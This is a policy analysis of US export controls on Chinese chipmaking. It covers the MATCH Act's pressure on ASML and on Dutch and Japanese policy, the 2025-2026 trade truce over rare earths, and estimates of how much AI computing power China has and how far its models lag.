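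The Dutch government objects above all to foreign control over Dutch exports. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". The government would rather decide licences case by case, IO+ reports. On a visit to Beijing in late November, Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen told reporters that his government was working to stop the bill. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

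The Netherlands also has a lot of money at stake. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's net sales in 2025, according to Zhang. The higher figure, 33 per cent, probably covers machine sales only. China's share fell to 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. ASML's finance chief expects a ban to reduce total revenue by 14 to 15 per cent, which equals about half of the company's Chinese sales in 2025, or three quarters at the 2026 share. The change to the servicing rules could reduce that loss, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

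A ban would harm industries beyond toolmaking. China makes about two thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* warns that without new DUV machines China could not expand that production, and that supplies of older memory chips would also tighten. This is a good argument against a countrywide ban, which would cover plants making car chips as well as those making accelerators, but a weaker one against restrictions on SMIC's advanced plants.

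Japan has stronger security reasons to join, including a territorial dispute with China, but it also has more to lose. Tokyo Electron earns a larger share of its revenue in China than ASML does, and Nikon's immersion machines fall under the countrywide ban. Japan also resisted an American request to extend controls to chipmaking chemicals, one of its main strengths. The Japanese government has tried to restrict sales without openly singling out China. Its 2023 equipment controls do not name China and require individual licences for most destinations. The MATCH Act would make this ambiguity hard to maintain, because American officials would have to certify that Japan's rules met a standard written for China.

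### Pressing the firm or its government

The United States could stop ASML's sales by threatening the company or by persuading the Dutch government to forbid them. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of when each approach works better.

In the model, a dominant state sells an input to a small country with two industries. One industry cannot produce without it. The other can also use a rival's technology, such as Huawei network equipment, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. The dominant state wants the second industry to stop using that technology.

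If the dominant state threatens firms one by one, each firm considers only its own loss from giving up the rival technology. Every firm that complies also makes the technology less useful to the rest, which makes them easier to persuade. A government would consider the combined loss and demand more in return. But the dominant state can threaten a government with harm to two of its industries, then have it use its domestic powers to change the behaviour of one of them.

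Let D1 and D2 be the two industries' profits from the dominant state's input. Let R be the second industry's profit from the rival technology when every firm uses it fully, and r the lower profit available from it after the others have stopped. In the simplest version, the dominant state can end all use of the rival technology

- by pressing firms, if D2 ≥ r
- by pressing the government, if D1 + D2 ≥ R

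Suppose R is 10 and r is 6. If D1 is 2 and D2 is 7, pressing firms works because 7 is more than 6, but pressing the government fails because the total of D1 and D2 is 9, which is less than 10. If D1 is 9 and D2 is 3, pressing firms fails because 3 is less than 6, but pressing the government works because the first industry's high dependence brings the total to 12.

ASML fits only part of this model. It is one large company, so the United States cannot weaken its resistance by playing many small firms off against each other. The United States also had little direct power over ASML when it wanted to stop the EUV sale of 2019. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the partisan newsletter Amuse on X, the machine had too little American content for Washington to block the sale, so American officials had to go through the Dutch prime minister. The newsletter wants to leave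 such bargaining to the president.

By October 2023, the United States had extended its rules to lithography machines with any American content, so it could restrict ASML's older immersion models directly. The Dutch government took over that licensing in September 2024, regaining formal authority after the United States had already settled the policy. Silicon UK's *China Says New Dutch Chip Export Rules Result Of 'Coercion'* notes that this did not change which machines ASML could export. The MATCH Act would make this sequence a standing procedure in which the United States would press the allied government first, then the company if that failed.

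Pressing suppliers separately has another drawback when they sell substitutes, because each one that stops selling makes the Chinese market more valuable to those that remain. Clayton and colleagues mention a similar case, in which the dominant state loses power as firms comply, although in the model's main case each firm that gives in makes resistance less rewarding for the others. The drawback favours bargaining with the Dutch and Japanese governments together, or at least giving them the same deadline.

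### What Europe could do

The European Union has joined the Dutch in objecting to the bill. The EU's most obvious legal defence is the Blocking Statute, the 1996 law against obeying certain American sanctions. If the European Commission added the MATCH Act to the statute's list of foreign laws, ASML could not lawfully comply with the act without the Commission's permission. ASML could also sue in European courts to recover its losses from the act.

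The EU's blocking statute has a poor record. In 2018 the Commission added the renewed American sanctions on Iran to the list of foreign laws that European companies must not obey, but most large European companies left Iran anyway because they valued the American market more. ASML depends on the United States even more, since its EUV light sources come from California. If it obeyed the statute, it could lose parts it needs for customers everywhere, but if it obeyed the United States, it could face penalties at home. The Commission would probably have to let ASML comply with the American rules, which would make the statute largely symbolic.

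The EU also has an Anti-Coercion Instrument, adopted in 2023. It allows tariffs and other retaliation against a country that uses trade or investment measures to force a change in European policy. The MATCH Act's deadline fits that description fairly well. But a large majority of member states would have to agree to use it, and many of them rely on the United States for military protection.

Europe could also use ASML's machines as leverage against China. In October 2025 the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, suggested restricting DUV exports if China withheld rare earths, according to Tom's Hardware's *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban*. Carrying out the threat would have been expensive, because ASML sold €2.4 billion worth of goods and services to China in one quarter of 2025, and more than 90 per cent of its Chinese orders were for DUV machines.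 A permanent American ban would remove most of this leverage, because Europe cannot threaten to stop sales that the United States already forbids.

### Chinese pressure on Japan and the Netherlands

China can punish allies for joining American controls. In the payoff table, if China reduces B's payoff for withholding by 2, the United States needs its own penalty to be above 6 instead of above 4 to get the same result.

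Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that Chinese officials had threatened Japan with severe retaliation if it tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. Toyota had privately told the Japanese government that it feared losing access to critical minerals.

China later retaliated against Japan over Taiwan instead. In November 2025 the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. China advised its citizens not to travel to Japan and stopped buying Japanese seafood. In January 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to Japanese military users and to anyone else who would strengthen Japan's armed forces. It also opened an anti-dumping investigation into Japanese dichlorosilane, a gas used to make chips. In February it put 20 Japanese organisations on its export control list and 20 more on a watch list.

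These measures had not made Takaichi withdraw her remarks. But the fall in Japan's yttrium imports showed that China could hurt Japanese industry without a complete embargo. The Japanese government must now expect similar treatment if it adopts the MATCH Act's controls.

Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple, cheap chips, is owned by China's Wingtech, which the United States put on the Entity List in December 2024. According to Dutch court documents, American officials said in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to avoid the same restrictions. On 30 September, a day after BIS extended the list to subsidiaries, the Dutch government gave itself the power to block Nexperia's decisions. It said it feared that the chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and denied acting under American pressure.

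Within days China barred exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, whose plant in Dongguan packaged most of the company's chips. Honda had to stop work at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of stoppages. In November, after a meeting between Trump and Xi, China exempted chips for civilian use and the Dutch government suspended its order.

The dispute shows how a threat to one industry can change a government's policy on another. Carmakers had no part in the argument over who ran Nexperia, but their losses put pressure on the Dutch government to settle it. The government's control over advanced lithography was little help in a dispute over parts that sell for a few cents, because using it would have cost ASML billions of euros.

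### Pax Silica

The United States has also tried to make cooperation attractive. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership covering the AI supply chain from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States at the start. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign then, and Taiwan took part as a guest. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined in early 2026.

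Among the members, Japan and South Korea make equipment, materials and memory, Australia has minerals, and the Gulf states have money and energy. If members agree to buy from one another's new mines and refineries, they can reduce the risk that Chinese producers will undercut these projects. Members also gain from cooperating, whereas the MATCH Act offers allies little except relief from a penalty.

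The partnership has so far produced more plans than supplies. After joining in April 2026, the Philippines agreed to set aside about 4,000 acres on Luzon for an industrial zone. But the partnership's declaration is not binding and does not require members to match each other's export controls or share stocks in a shortage. Japan's membership from the beginning did not prevent its yttrium shortage.

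## How the United States and China have traded restrictions since 2025

The Chinese export licences that left Japan short of yttrium began as retaliation against the United States. From April 2025 the two governments responded to each other's tariffs and export controls with new ones, and in November 2025 they suspended many of these measures for a year. Most of those suspensions now run until 10 January 2027. China's hold on mineral supplies has helped persuade the United States to drop or suspend several new restrictions. But talks have not removed the main American controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines, which date from 2022 to 2024.

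### From tariffs to magnets

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on most of the world. Two days later, China announced tariffs of its own and began requiring licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. It also barred exports of dual-use goods to 16 American organisations, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). China put 11 others on its "unreliable entity list", which bans them from trading with China or making new investments there. Tariffs soon reached 145 per cent on Chinese goods and 125 per cent on American ones, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).

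China had used minerals to retaliate before 2025. The USCC links China's restrictions on gallium and germanium to American chip controls. In 2025 China also restricted minerals in response to tariffs, and this time some American factories ran out.

The two sides agreed in Geneva in May to cut most of the new tariffs for 90 days. American officials expected rare earth shipments to recover, but Chinese approvals came slowly. In late May the Commerce Department stopped the three main suppliers of chip design software from selling to China. Trivium China's *US lifts ban on EDA software sales to China* (2025) describes the ban as a response to the delays. The United States also restricted exports of ethane, a raw material for plastics, and planned to cancel some Chinese students' visas.

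In London in June, China agreed to supply rare earths and magnets "up front", according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*. The United States lifted the software and ethane restrictions on 2 July. Two weeks later Nvidia said it expected licences to sell the H20 in China again.

### The autumn escalation and the Busan truce

On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which extends Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. BIS calculated in *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) that suspending the rule for a year would save exporters only 245 licence applications. That figure probably understates the rule's reach, because many exporters would drop a customer instead of applying.

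China responded on 9 October with six notices covering five more rare earths, the equipment and know-how for processing them, battery materials, industrial diamonds and foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce.

The table combines the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) with the law firm Pillsbury's account of the Chinese notices.

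| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls suspended | The six October notices; the ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States; the April 2025 company listings | The Affiliates Rule |
| Export controls kept | Licences for the seven rare earths, gallium, germanium, tungsten, indium and others; the ban on dual-use exports to the US military | Controls on AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines; the Entity List |
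| Tariffs and fees suspended or cut | A 24 per cent tariff; port fees on American ships | The higher "reciprocal" tariff; 10 points of the tariff imposed over fentanyl; port fees on Chinese ships |
| Tariffs kept | 10 per cent | 10 per cent, plus the rest of the fentanyl tariff and older duties |

According to the White House, China also promised to end its investigations of American chip companies, let Nexperia's Chinese plant resume exports, and buy at least 25 million tonnes of American soybeans a year until 2028.

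The two governments described the mineral terms differently. The White House announced that China would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, which it called the "de facto removal" of controls imposed since 2023. Pillsbury found no mention of such licences in the notices MOFCOM published after the summit. The disagreement was still open a year later. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, American negotiators urged China to honour its rare earth commitments in a video call on 6 November 2026, while the Chinese side complained about new American restrictions.

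### Extensions and new restrictions in late 2026

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down most of Trump's tariffs, including the ones he had used to bargain with China. He can still impose tariffs under Section 301, a law against unfair foreign trade practices, but only after an investigation and public comment. Export controls are now the faster option, because BIS can issue them without notice.

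Trump and Xi met in May and again in Washington in September. Before the September meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce, due to end on 10 November, would last two more months while the governments explored a "bigger deal". He said China was meeting its soybean commitment but falling short on other farm goods (ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026)). The two sides also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods (The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026)).

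In early November BIS extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January, and MOFCOM did the same for its October notices and company listings. On 15 November, days before the Trump-Xi summit in Shenzhen, BIS released its rule on data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies. MOFCOM said the rule violated the leaders' understandings and warned of countermeasures. But on 24 November it extended the suspension of the gallium, germanium and antimony ban to 27 January.

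The next day the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on 14 economies that it accuses of building too much factory capacity. Kelley Drye's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Overcapacity Tariffs On 14 Of 16 Economies Investigated* (2026) puts the general rate for China at 20 per cent, which could rise to 40 per cent if China does not address the complaints. The 20 per cent would include an existing tariff over forced labour, so the increase would be at most 10 points, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). People familiar with the details told Bloomberg that total tariffs would stay within the levels agreed with China.

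China added a restriction of its own on 30 November. Exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, including models that can move at 20 kilometres an hour, and for their joints and software. The commerce ministry said armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal (Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026)). Reuters's *China imposes export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026) suggests that China may want to use its near-monopoly in many robotics supply chains as leverage.

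Trump says Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of 2026. Several deadlines follow soon after it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami |
| 29 December | China's robot licences take effect |
| 5 January 2027 | Public comment on the proposed American tariffs closes |
| 10 January | Suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and China's October 2025 notices expire |
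| 25 January | Hearings on the American tariffs begin |
| 27 January | Suspension of China's gallium, germanium and antimony ban expires |
| 17 February | Data centres already renting large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need American licences |

### Did minerals change American chip controls?

The United States withdrew or relaxed three new technology restrictions during the exchange. The H20 restriction lasted about three months, the software ban about five weeks, and the Affiliates Rule six weeks before its suspension. The evidence that minerals mattered is strong for the software ban and the Affiliates Rule. The United States imposed the software ban in response to the rare earth delays, and suspended the Affiliates Rule in exchange for a pause in China's October controls, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains.

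The H20 is harder to judge because officials gave conflicting accounts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration had "put that in the trade deal with the magnets" (Malay Mail, 2025). According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), Bessent called the H20 restriction "a negotiating chip", although he had told Congress a month earlier that the rare earth agreement was not a "quid pro quo". Pekingnology reports that MOFCOM replied that the United States had approved the chip on its own initiative.

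Lutnick and MOFCOM each had a reason to describe the sale as they did. Lutnick was defending it against critics at home and could present it as a concession made in exchange for magnets. MOFCOM did not want to owe the United States anything for a chip that Chinese officials soon told companies not to buy. According to Fortune (2025), Chinese pressure likely played a role. That seems right, but Nvidia's lobbying probably did too.

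The older American controls are better evidence of how much leverage minerals give China. None of them appears in the White House's list of American concessions. China banned gallium and germanium sales in response to the December 2024 controls on memory and chipmaking machines, but it suspended the ban while those controls stayed in force. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had asked the United States to ease the control on high-bandwidth memory, but the United States has not done so. The January 2026 policy on the H200 did loosen an older control, but no public evidence ties that policy to minerals.

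So far China has used its minerals to get new restrictions reversed and tariffs reduced, but it has not got the United States to give up the controls that limit Chinese chipmaking. Its leverage may also have deterred American officials from announcing other restrictions. The USCC says the need to avoid further escalation limited American options in 2025. This deterrent effect is hard to observe, and the data centre rule shows that it has limits.

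### Why both sides prefer pauses to repeal

A suspended restriction returns on a set date unless officials act. BIS, for example, suspended the Affiliates Rule and scheduled its return in the same document. A government can therefore retaliate by letting a suspension lapse, which takes no new legal work and looks less aggressive than a new ban. Bloomberg made this point about the gallium ban in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, published in The Straits Times.

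Short pauses also let each side check what it has received before renewing. China's soybean purchases are spread over three years, and rare earth shipments depend on thousands of licensing decisions. If the United States had repealed the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, it would have had less to withhold when it judged that China was falling behind on its commitments.

Pillsbury warned its clients that China could restore its controls before the suspensions expire if relations worsened. Companies therefore have to prepare for restrictions that are not in force. Even with the Affiliates Rule suspended, American exporters must look into a foreign customer's ownership when they see signs of a link to a listed company.

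Governments can repeal restrictions when the stakes are low. In November 2025, China ended its measures against 15 American organisations it had listed that March but only suspended those against the 16 it had listed in April, according to Libnanews' *China–United States* (2026).

### Why China extended its pause after the data centre rule

China gave up little by extending the gallium suspension, because MOFCOM can still slow licence approvals without announcing anything. The damage from the American rule was also uncertain, since BIS may grant licences to the data centres the rule covers. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, told Bloomberg that China was "having some patience" and that its response would depend on the harm to Chinese companies. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce, but retained a "re-escalation switch"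 in case the next American chip restriction went further.

Xi also had political reasons to wait. He faces a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027 and has put great effort into his relationship with Trump. Trump had just pressed Nvidia to reinstate Jensen Huang, a prominent advocate of selling chips to China. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thinks China probably planned the extension before Huang's return but may have announced it early as a signal to Trump.

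Zhou also said China recognises that American agencies have "different practices", which would let China blame officials rather than the president for the rule. But BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and Treasury Secretary Bessent is also the chief American negotiator of the truce.

### How using a restriction weakens it

Some of the largest moves in the exchange were threats. Trump never imposed the 100 per cent tariff, and China suspended most of its October 2025 notices before they took effect. China's April 2025 licensing rules for rare earths, however, stopped deliveries and halted some car production.

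A shortage shows buyers that the supplier will cut them off, which a threat alone may not do. It also raises prices outside the supplier's country, makes new plants profitable and makes public money easier to obtain. Three months after China introduced the rare earth licences, the Pentagon bought its stake in MP Materials and guaranteed the company's prices. A near-monopolist's power falls steeply when buyers find even a small alternative supply, so China could lose much of its leverage long before most of its market is gone.

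MOFCOM has tried to slow this process. It licenses enough exports to keep many factories running, and Chinese officials warned foreign companies in 2025 that they might be cut off if they stockpiled rare earths, according to the USCC. Companies with small stocks have more to fear from the next threat, but they also have more reason to pay for another supplier.

American restrictions have the same effect in China. The software ban lasted only five weeks, but Chinese chip designers learned that they could lose their tools because of a dispute over magnets, so they trusted their suppliers less even after sales resumed.

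### A stable truce or a race to escape?

On one reading, the truce is stable because each government learned in 2025 that the other could do serious damage, and each now keeps its restrictions below the level that would end it. The events of November 2026 fit this reading well. The United States tightened its chip rules and proposed tariffs, and China threatened countermeasures and added robot controls, but neither ended a suspension.

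On the other reading, both sides are stalling until they depend less on each other. The United States is paying for magnet plants and a mineral stockpile, while China makes its chipmakers buy domestic equipment and restricts imports of Nvidia chips. Xi said in 2020 that China should make foreign supply chains more dependent on it to create a "powerful countermeasure and deterrent capability" against a cutoff. The USCC argues that China is also trying to remove its own weaknesses.

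Both readings imply a truce for now, but they differ on how long it can last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side would lose 100 from a breakdown today, while either could gain 50 from restrictions that the truce prevents. If new mines and refineries reduce the American loss by 25 per cent a year, the United States would do better to break the truce after about 2.4 years. If China's loss falls by 10 per cent a year, the same would be true for China after about 6.6 years. China could foresee that the United States would get there first, so it would have a reason to act before then, either by restricting mineral exports while that would still hurt the United States or by trading that leverage for lasting concessions.

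New refineries alone do not show whether a government expects the truce to last, since one that did might still want some insurance. How much each side spends or gives up for independence while supplies are flowing would be better evidence. If Congress let the price guarantees lapse and China let its companies buy H200s freely, both would be accepting dependence. Replacing the two-month suspensions with repeal would also suggest this, as would long general licences that allowed foreign buyers to build large stocks, because China would be giving up some of its ability to cause a sudden shortage.

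Current spending fits the second interpretation better, but neither side can end its dependence on the other soon. Heavy rare earths will remain scarce outside China for years, and forecasts put commercial Chinese EUV machines well into the 2030s. A truce that both sides regard as temporary could therefore last a long time.

The MATCH Act may provide an early test. If Congress passes it in the defence bill this month, China will have to decide by 10 January whether to renew its suspensions while the United States prepares to tighten controls on chipmaking machines. Those controls matter far more to China than the restrictions it has negotiated relief from so far.

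## Measured effects of the controls

American negotiators have kept the main controls on AI chips and chipmaking machines out of the truce with China, which makes sense only if the controls achieve something. China almost certainly has less AI computing power than it would have had without them. Despite this shortage, its best models have stayed only about seven months behind American ones. The evidence on what the controls cost the countries that impose them is older and more limited than either side of the debate suggests.

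### How much computing each country has

The two governments do not publish comparable totals. In April 2026, ChinaTalk added up the chips Chinese companies had obtained through four channels.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
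| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is fairly reliable because the sellers are public companies, but the figure for rented chips is much less so. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents for the amount that Chinese companies might be renting.

A companion article in ChinaTalk started from demand and also arrived at 2.8 million chips. It estimated how much work China's AI companies need their chips to do, then how many chips that would take. The result depends heavily on utilisation, the fraction of its top speed that a chip reaches in practice. If chips run at 20 per cent of top speed instead of 40, the same work needs twice as many. The two writers did not compare estimates beforehand, so their agreement is encouraging, but they accept that their errors may have cancelled out.

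According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese brands other than Huawei. ChinaTalk's broader total would be about 14 per cent of the world's computing, or a fifth of what the five American companies own. ChinaTalk's total overlaps with the American companies' holdings because some of the chips that Chinese companies rent belong to American ones.

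The gap between leading AI developers is wider. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates that the top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese labs, even counting rented chips, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* This ratio compares labs, but some accounts wrongly apply it to the two countries as a whole. IFP puts China's total for 2026 at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, and 16 times that would be about 74 million, almost four times the world total a year earlier.

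Chinese officials reported 2,592 exaflops (billions of billions of operations per second) of AI computing power at the end of September 2026, up 146 per cent in a year, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa (*Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса*). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) gives an earlier official total in 16-bit operations. If officials still count that way, the new figure equals about 2.6 million H100s. That is closer to the outside estimates than one might expect, although it is unclear which chips the officials include.

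### What China would have had without the controls

To measure the effect of the controls, researchers must estimate how much computing power China would have had without them. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, a weakened chip, before April 2025, and ChinaTalk counts these as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If the same customers had bought 1.5 million H100s instead, China would have gained another 1.3 million H100-equivalents. But H100s cost more. If they cost twice as much and budgets were fixed, customers would have bought about 750,000, and the loss from the controls would be roughly 520,000 H100-equivalents.

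Smuggling made up for part of that loss, or most of it on the lower estimate, since few buyers would pay smugglers for chips they could order from Nvidia. Neither estimate covers the period after April 2025, when legal sales to China nearly stopped while American companies were buying more than ever. ByteDance and Alibaba's applications to install 1.12 million H200s in Southeast Asia give some idea of the unmet demand. ChinaTalk calculates that approving them would have added about as much computing power as China's entire rented supply.

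Another measure of the effect is delay. If China reaches in June a level of computing that it would otherwise have reached in March, the controls have delayed it by three months. ChinaTalk used this measure for the November 2026 rule on rented chips, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. About half of the spread in its results comes from uncertainty over how many rentals the rule will stop.

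Money also explains part of the gap. American companies invested about ten times as much in data centres as Chinese companies in 2025, according to a Rhodium Group estimate in BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026). China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. So China would probably have far fewer chips than the United States even in a free market. But low spending is partly a result of the controls, because companies cannot spend money on chips that nobody will sell them. Since January 2026, the Chinese government's own limits on H200 imports have added to the shortage, so attributing all of this year's shortage to American rules would overstate their effect.

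### How far behind Chinese models are

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, every frontier model since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14, according to Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025 (NDTV).

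The measured gap between American and Chinese models varies a lot with the timing of releases. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but ninth by September, after several American companies released new models, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In November, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on that index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 (Tom's Hardware, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The index had changed its methods in between, so part of the difference may come from the tests. Release dates also understate the American lead, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk would add about two months to the lead to account for this.

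A lag of seven months looks small next to a sixteenfold difference in computing. IFP's explanation is that computing buys progress at a steeply diminishing rate. From how abilities have grown with computing in the past, it calculates that the American advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. A simple formula gives the same result:

lead in months = 12 × ln(R) / ln(g)

Here R is the ratio of the leader's computing to the follower's, and g is the factor by which the leader's effective computing, which includes better algorithms, grows each year. With R at 16, a 13-month lead implies a g of about 13. If China's computing doubled, R would fall to 8 and the lead to a little under 10 months. So on this reasoning, even controls that halved China's computing would delay its models by only about three months.

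IFP attributes the remaining difference to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. It estimates that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of the 13 months this way. Anthropic and OpenAI have accused several Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. The Chinese government denies this, and Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to its architecture. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that the benefits vary widely from one ability to another. IFP's two figures are consistent with the observed lag, but it had little evidence for its estimate of distillation's contribution. The lag would be the same if computing mattered less and Chinese labs distilled less than IFP estimates.

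### Can better methods replace chips?

Chinese developers have made important efficiency gains. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) points to Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, which ran on H20s, as a sign that better software and model design were eroding the advantage the controls had created. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a stronger claim from the Brookings Institution that the controls may have sped up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to use their chips more efficiently.

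Efficiency mostly helps labs with little computing stay close behind richer ones. Epoch AI describes three routes for such a lab: finding better methods faster than richer labs, copying their methods, and training on the outputs of their models. Only the first could put it ahead, and richer labs have an advantage there because they can run more experiments. American labs can also adopt what Chinese labs publish. When DeepSeek finds a way to halve the cost of training, an American lab can use it on 16 times as much computing.

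### What developers say and which chips they used

Chinese companies have been unusually open about shortages since the November 2026 rule. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow and updates would be late, and Alibaba's Eddie Wu said its computing shortage could worsen over the next two years (Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). Zhipu's GLM-5.5, due in November, may slip into 2027. Executives may exaggerate shortages to excuse slow progress, but these companies also had reason to play them down to reassure investors.

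Before the rule, Alvin Wang Graylin called the scarcity of computing "a managed condition rather than a crisis" in Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, because Chinese labs had reorganised their work around it.

The November rule took effect while American companies were making distillation harder, so either could explain a wider gap in 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects the later training behind intermediate updates, while losing rented chips affects the huge initial training runs for new flagship models. If flagships come late but updates keep improving, the chip rule is the more likely cause.

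Most leading Chinese models have depended on American hardware. Only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). More recently, Will DePue, a former researcher at OpenAI, a competitor of the Chinese developers, said his analysis showed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from export to China (Singh). This is one researcher's inference from the models themselves. Even if he is right, the companies may have rented the chips abroad rather than smuggled them.

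### Training one model and serving millions of people

A country with few chips can still concentrate them on training one excellent model, but it needs many more to let people use it. Heim argues in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that total computing power will therefore matter more than test scores. A Chinese model could equal the best American one while Chinese companies had too few chips to run it across the economy.

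Moonshot nearly ran out of server capacity in 2026 and stopped taking new subscribers, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. Weaker chips do best at serving users, and the H20's memory arguably makes it better than the H100 at this task. Chinese AI has reached a mass market despite the shortage, as ByteDance's chatbot alone has about 380 million monthly users.

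Estimates of how many chips it takes to serve AI users vary widely. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million people a month. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and used roughly half of them to serve around a billion users. That is about seven times as many chips per user as in the IAPS estimate. Part of the difference is probably that OpenAI's users ask for more and its models are larger. The IAPS figure is best read as the number of people DeepSeek could serve with short, simple answers.

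### Failed controls and controls that nobody applied

China's strong models don't prove that the controls failed, though critics often cite them as proof. According to ChinaTalk's April totals, 52 per cent of China's computing came from legal imports, which the United States had permitted, and rented chips, which it had left largely alone. Smuggled chips, which did break the rules, made up 16 per cent. The remaining 32 per cent came from Chinese brands, some of which used processors that TSMC had made for them.

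DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s that Nvidia had sold legally, so the model is very weak evidence about whether denying chips works. It does show that the 2022 threshold was badly designed. Similarly, a model trained in Malaysia before November 2026 shows only that Chinese companies made good use of a route that was still open. Smuggling is a failure of enforcement, but nobody can say how large a failure, because estimates of smuggled chips range from about 200,000 to well over a million H100-equivalents.

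This uncertainty also lets supporters of the controls blame any disappointing result on weak enforcement. No one has properly tested the claim that strict controls would have produced a much larger American lead. The November rule could test it if BIS publishes how many licences it grants and the rentals in Johor visibly shrink. Without that information, a small effect in 2027 could again mean either that the rule did not work or that BIS did not apply it.

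### What the controls cost American suppliers

The best-known estimate of costs comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and covers controls imposed before the AI boom had fully reached chipmakers' profits. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines American companies whose Chinese customers became subject to controls, measuring how much further the suppliers' share prices fell than wider market movements would explain. The suppliers lost $130 billion in market value, or $857 million on average, which implies about 150 affected companies. CEPA notes that bank lending to these companies, their profitability and their employment also fell, and that they struggled to find replacement customers in the United States or allied countries.

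A fall in share prices measures the losses investors expected, and gains from the AI boom have since far outweighed those losses. In three months of 2026, Nvidia alone earned the equivalent of almost half the $130 billion. It would presumably have earned more with free access to China, but the boom makes that loss hard to see in company accounts.

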